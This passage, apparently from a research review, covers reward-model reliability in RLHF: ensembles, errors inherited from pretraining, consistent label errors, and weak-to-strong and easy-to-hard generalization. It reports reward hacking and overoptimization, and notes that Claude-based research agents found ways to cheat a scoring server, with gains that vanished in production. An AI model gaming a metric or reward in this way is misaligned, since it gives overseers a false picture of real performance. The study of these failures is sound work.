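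On Reddit summaries, average held-out accuracy was 65.8%, 69.3% and 71.4% at the three sizes, and on helpfulness comparisons it was 66.7%, 68.5% and 69.2%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 1.5 points per doubling of model size on summaries and 0.7 on helpfulness, close to the slopes Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found with other models. Within each group of 25 models, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points, so ordinary testing would have given little reason to choose one over another.

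Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the comparisons determine how a reward model scores answers like the labelled ones, but its scores for other answers depend partly on chance.

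When one reward model selected the best of n answers, the others scored its choice lower than it had. The difference was much larger for reward models from a different pretraining run than for those from the same run. Some of the selecting model's errors must therefore have come from its pretraining, and fine-tuning it again on the same comparisons did not remove them. The gap between the two groups did not disappear as the models grew, so a larger base model can make a reward model more accurate and still pass on its own errors.

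### Combining reward models

Averaging the scores of reward models that make different errors should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models, using a larger T5 reward model to judge the results. With 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-n selection on summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the initial policy's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five fine-tuning runs from one base model reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five separately pretrained models reached 90%.

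The same ordering appeared in reinforcement learning. Scores from the larger T5 model, which served as the judge, fell under strong optimization most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. With those ensembles, scores fell only when the members had 220 million parameters, so both size and variety in pretraining seem to have helped. These results may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. When the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, more of the policies got worse under strong optimization.

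Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n with an ensemble of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A gold reward model labelled their comparisons, whereas *Helping or Herding?* used mostly human labels. Human labels may contain biases that every member of an ensemble learns.

Even separately pretrained reward models shared errors. Training policies against them doubled the length of the summaries, although the summaries people preferred in the comparisons were only slightly longer than those they rejected. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make mistakes. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so their average did too. An ensemble is most useful where its members disagree, but on answers very different from the labelled ones, they can all be wrong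 in the same direction.

### Errors inherited from a shared base model

Two reward models built on the same base model are a weak check on each other, even if they were trained on different comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that this applies to an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. These reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the overoptimization.

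Later work found inherited errors in widely used reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer to a prompt, then uses word lists from psychology to see which values the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens express. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma. The base models' token probabilities showed the same differences before any reward training, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both families on the same amount of preference data from the same source.

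Many publicly available reward models have similar origins. In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A developer who combined several of them might get an ensemble whose members make many of the same errors.

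## Tests on tasks harder than the labelled ones

When optimization shifts a policy's answers away from the labelled ones, retraining the reward model on new comparisons can help, but only if judges can tell which of two new answers is better. They usually can, unless the task is too hard for them. A judge who can't follow two proofs will either leave the pair unlabelled or choose the proof that looks more convincing, and a reward model that predicts such choices more accurately isn't necessarily better at recognizing a good answer.

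### How a closer fit can lower true accuracy

Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers to hard medical questions. In 200 of the pairs, the worse answer cites an impressive but irrelevant study. The judges can't check the citation, so they prefer the worse answer in all 200 pairs. They judge the other 800 correctly.

One reward model has learned a general sense of medical accuracy and picks the better answer 90% of the time, both when the judges chose it and when they didn't. It therefore agrees with the judges on 720 of the 800 pairs where they chose the better answer and 20 of the 200 where they chose the worse one. A second reward model has also learned the judges' bias towards citations, and predicts their choice in 95% of both kinds of pair. It therefore picks the better answer in 760 of the 800 pairs but only 10 of the 200.

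| Errors in the labels | Reward model | Agrees with the judges | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | general sense of accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| Consistent | closer fit to the judges | 95% | 77% |
| Random | general sense of accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| Random | closer fit to the judges | 77% | 95% |

The last two rows assume the same number of errors, but on random pairs. No reward model can then predict which labels are wrong, so it can agree with the judges more often only by picking the better answer more often. Larger models may also tolerate random errors better. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for a reward model with 86 million parameters, while 33% had to be swapped to halve it for a 2-billion-parameter model of a different design.

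The closer fit would score higher on a held-out test whether the errors are consistent or random. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes a similar problem outside reward modelling, where models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the training and validation sets had the same errors. Real preference data contain many doubtful labels. When *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used an automatic method to flag 100 suspicious samples, annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled. The overall error rate can't be estimated from this figure because the method selected likely errors.

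Picking the highest-scoring answer amplifies a consistent error in the reward model. If one answer in ten contains an irrelevant citation, and the reward model scores those answers above all others, best-of-16 returns one of them 81% of the time. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), consistently scoring good answers too low tends to delay learning, while scoring bad answers too high in a way the policy can exploit can stall training or make it collapse.

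### Labels from a smaller model

To compare flawed labels with better ones, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the judge. They trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on the human labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, and the share of the gap recovered is

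(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is 65% accurate and the ceiling is 75%, a student that reaches 66% recovers 10% of the gap, and one that copies the teacher exactly recovers none of it.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues ran the same experiment on 22 language-understanding datasets and on chess puzzles.

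| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | roughly constant |

With a constant share of 10%, a larger student trained on flawed labels still improves, but only a tenth as much as it would with human labels. In the example above, if a larger model raised the ceiling from 75% to 80%, the student's accuracy would rise from 66% to 66.5%.

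When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the human labels often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point added about 5 percentage points to the share recovered, but finding that point required the human labels. First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 points, though part of this gain may come from the text itself, since people or stronger models had written some of the answers. With both changes, the share reached 30% to 40%.

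Two methods that helped on other tasks did not solve the problem. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess but not on reward modelling. An extra loss that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the typical share on language understanding from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap, but it required knowing roughly how the correct labels were distributed. Burns and colleagues did not explain why reward modelling was so much harder. They measured only the students' accuracy and did not optimize a policy against them.

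### Higher shares, smaller gaps

More recent experiments with open models have recovered much more of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion on a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers spent seven days improving on earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents based on Claude then worked on the problem for another five days and recovered 97%.

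The agents could submit their attempts to a server that scored them against the true labels, so they could keep whatever happened to work on that dataset. A developer whose judges can't label the hard cases wouldn't have the true labels to score against. Anthropic also reported that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat and warned about overfitting to the metric. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the improvement disappeared in production.

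*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment on six preference datasets. One pair of models had a Llama teacher with 1 billion parameters and a Llama student with 8 billion. The other had a Qwen3 teacher with 1.7 billion and a Qwen3 student with 8 billion. The table shows how many points higher each student's held-out accuracy was than its teacher's when the student trained directly on the teacher's labels.

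| Dataset | Llama gain | Llama share recovered | Qwen3 gain | Qwen3 share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 32% | −3.1 | −88% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 3.1 | 99% | 0.5 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 73% | −0.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 3.1 | 123% | 1.5 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 146% | 0.8 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | 1.0 | 56% | −0.5 | −19% |

The extreme percentages come from dividing by very small gaps. On UltraFeedback, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the dataset's own labels was only about half a point more accurate than its teacher, so a loss of 0.4 points counts as −89%. The gains in points are easier to interpret. All six Llama students beat their teachers, but three of the six Qwen3 students did worse than theirs. These results don't contradict the low shares in the 2023 study, where the students often used many orders of magnitude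 more compute than their teachers.

Le and colleagues then tested each student, without further training, on the other datasets in the same category (helpfulness or harmlessness). The students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests, by 2.4 points on average, but were 6.4 points below the ceiling on average, compared with 1.0 on the dataset they had trained on. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. The rest remained even when the student learned from the original labels, so changing datasets reduced accuracy far more than learning from a smaller model did.

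### From easier problems to harder ones

When labels on hard tasks are unreliable, a developer can collect reliable labels on easy ones and hope that the reward model's judgement carries over. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained policies and reward models with 7 and 34 billion parameters only on levels 1 to 3, and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard. The reward models learned from labels on whether each step or final answer was correct, rather than from comparisons.

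The reward models were used mainly for weighted voting, in which the policy writes many solutions and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its reward score. With up to 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy and reward model solved 52.5% of 500 test problems of all levels. An unweighted majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for a policy of that size trained on easy problems. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on the hard problems, which is good evidence that the reward model's scoring generalized to them.

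The 34-billion-parameter reward model significantly improved the 7-billion-parameter policy, and the smaller reward model could still improve the larger policy. Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting and only matched the majority vote. Sun and colleagues suspected overoptimization, because best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score, while weighted voting also requires many solutions to agree.

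The 7-billion-parameter policy was also trained by reinforcement learning, using a reward model of the same size. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved problems.

| Training data | Stage | Easy problems solved, of 238 | Hard problems solved, of 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | before reinforcement learning | 67 | 32 |
| | easy problems, final answers checked | 100 | 37 |
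| | all problems, with the reward model | 108 | 39 |
| MetaMath | before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 |
| | easy problems, final answers checked | 121 | 40 |
| | all problems, with the reward model | 128 | 42 |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. When the reward model and the hard problems were added to training, the policy solved only two more hard problems in each case, a difference that could easily be chance. With another algorithm, iterated DPO, training on problems of all levels reduced the number of hard problems solved from 39 to 28 on the MetaMath data. The evidence for using these reward models on hard problems therefore comes much more from voting than from reinforcement learning.

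The results on programming problems were more encouraging. Reward models trained on introductory problems picked one of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. This raised the number of fully solved problems, compared with using a single program, from 8 to 15 out of 300 with 7-billion-parameter models and from 10 to 32 with 34-billion-parameter models. The policy and the reward model were both larger in the second case, so the larger gain may have come from better programs to choose from.

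Later studies have mostly trained models to solve problems rather than to judge solutions, and they disagree about whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy instances improved results on hard ones with every method it tested except plain fine-tuning on examples. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest tenth of an academic test did well on slightly harder questions but quickly got worse from the middle of the difficulty range upward. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on easier problems did not carry over to harder ones. Sun and colleagues expected judging to carry over better than solving, so these failures are only indirect evidence about reward models.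 The studies probably disagree partly because the gap between easy and hard problems differs from one to another.

### The gap between labels and intent

A reward model can miss what people want because it fails to predict the labels or because the labels themselves are wrong. If w is the value of an answer to the people the system serves, g is the value implied by the labels and r is the reward model's score, all on the same scale, then

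w − r = (w − g) + (g − r).

The experiments with gold reward models measure only g − r, because they treat the gold scores as the true values. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. They pointed out that labellers sometimes choose options that only appear to match their intent, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

A larger reward model can shrink g − r without changing w − g. In the medical example, a gold model trained on the judges' choices would rate the reward model that favours irrelevant citations above the other, even though the citation-favouring one picks the better answer less often.

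Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't close this gap, because the reward model then inherits the language model's blind spots, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out. The 2023 experiment with small teachers has a similar limit on its reward-modelling task, where it uses human preferences as the ground truth. It therefore measures how well a student overcomes a small model's mistakes, but not how well it overcomes a person's. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing tasks with answers that a program can check.

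### What the larger model has learned to represent

If pretraining supplies the right features and the labels only have to indicate which ones to use, even flawed labels could be enough. On this optimistic view, larger students should disagree with their judges mainly where the judges are wrong, and true accuracy should rise with size even if the labels stay the same.

The pessimistic reading is that a large model also represents what the judges will think, including their mistakes. Predicting the judges' answers fits the labels better than predicting the correct answers, so enough training would favour it. Burns and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, call a model that does this a human simulator. If this reading is right, larger reward models should reproduce consistent mistakes more faithfully, and more labels from the same judges should eventually lower true accuracy.

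The best evidence for optimism is that larger students agreed less with their teachers than smaller students did, including on reward modelling and especially where the teacher was wrong. They evidently did not copy every mistake, even though they were able to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a teacher's labels for language-understanding tasks, then used the true labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the models' internal vectors. The classifier was 78% accurate, compared with 72% when the models had not been fine-tuned first and 82% for models fine-tuned entirely on true labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct concept easier to extract, but fitting the classifier still required some true labels.

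Experiments on pretraining also support the optimistic reading. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models from 317 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 154 checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The students learned only a linear head, using labels from teacher models with about 1 billion parameters. Students built on early checkpoints did not outperform their teachers, but those built on later ones did. Parameter count stayed the same within each series, so the improvement must have come from pretraining. The improvement closely followed how well a linear classifier could recover the correct preferences from each checkpoint, although that is partly to be expected because the student is itself a linear classifier.

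Accuracy eventually stopped improving, which Yao and colleagues attributed to consistent errors in the labels. In their simplified theory, the bound on the student's squared error contains the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures how far the labels consistently pull the student away from the truth and μ measures how strongly the true pattern pulls it back. More training doesn't remove this term. The plateau fits the theory, but it could also have occurred because further pretraining had stopped improving the relevant features.

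The fall in accuracy during training supports the pessimistic reading, as do tests in which the teacher's mistakes were easy to predict. In one, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's opinion to every prompt so that the student could copy it. The average share of the gap recovered on language-understanding tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. In another, they replaced a teacher's predictable errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. The number of errors was unchanged, so the improvement came from making them unpredictable. Theoretical work also supports this reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, and recommends against training for too long on the teacher's labels.

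Human mistakes may be much easier for a pretrained model to predict than a small language model's mistakes. Pretraining text is full of human opinions and misconceptions but contains few examples of a particular small model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warned that their results may be too optimistic for models that learn from people. Human knowledge in the pretraining text may also have made the correct answers unusually easy to elicit, and that advantage would disappear on problems nobody has solved.

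If a model represents both the truth and the judges' mistakes, the training method could help determine which it uses. Le and colleagues added a penalty that kept the student's internal vectors close to those of the original base model. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, this raised the student's gain over its teacher from 1.7 to 3.6 points on that dataset and from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. But a Qwen3 student trained the same way still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on the helpfulness data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes the evaluator to the model during training, so that the model can attribute the mistakes to that evaluator, and then describes an ideal evaluator when the model is in use.

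Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-grade children label data for the strongest models. Researchers could train reward models of several sizes on such labels and have experts grade the results. This would show whether larger models copy human mistakes more often or, as they did with small teacher models, less often.
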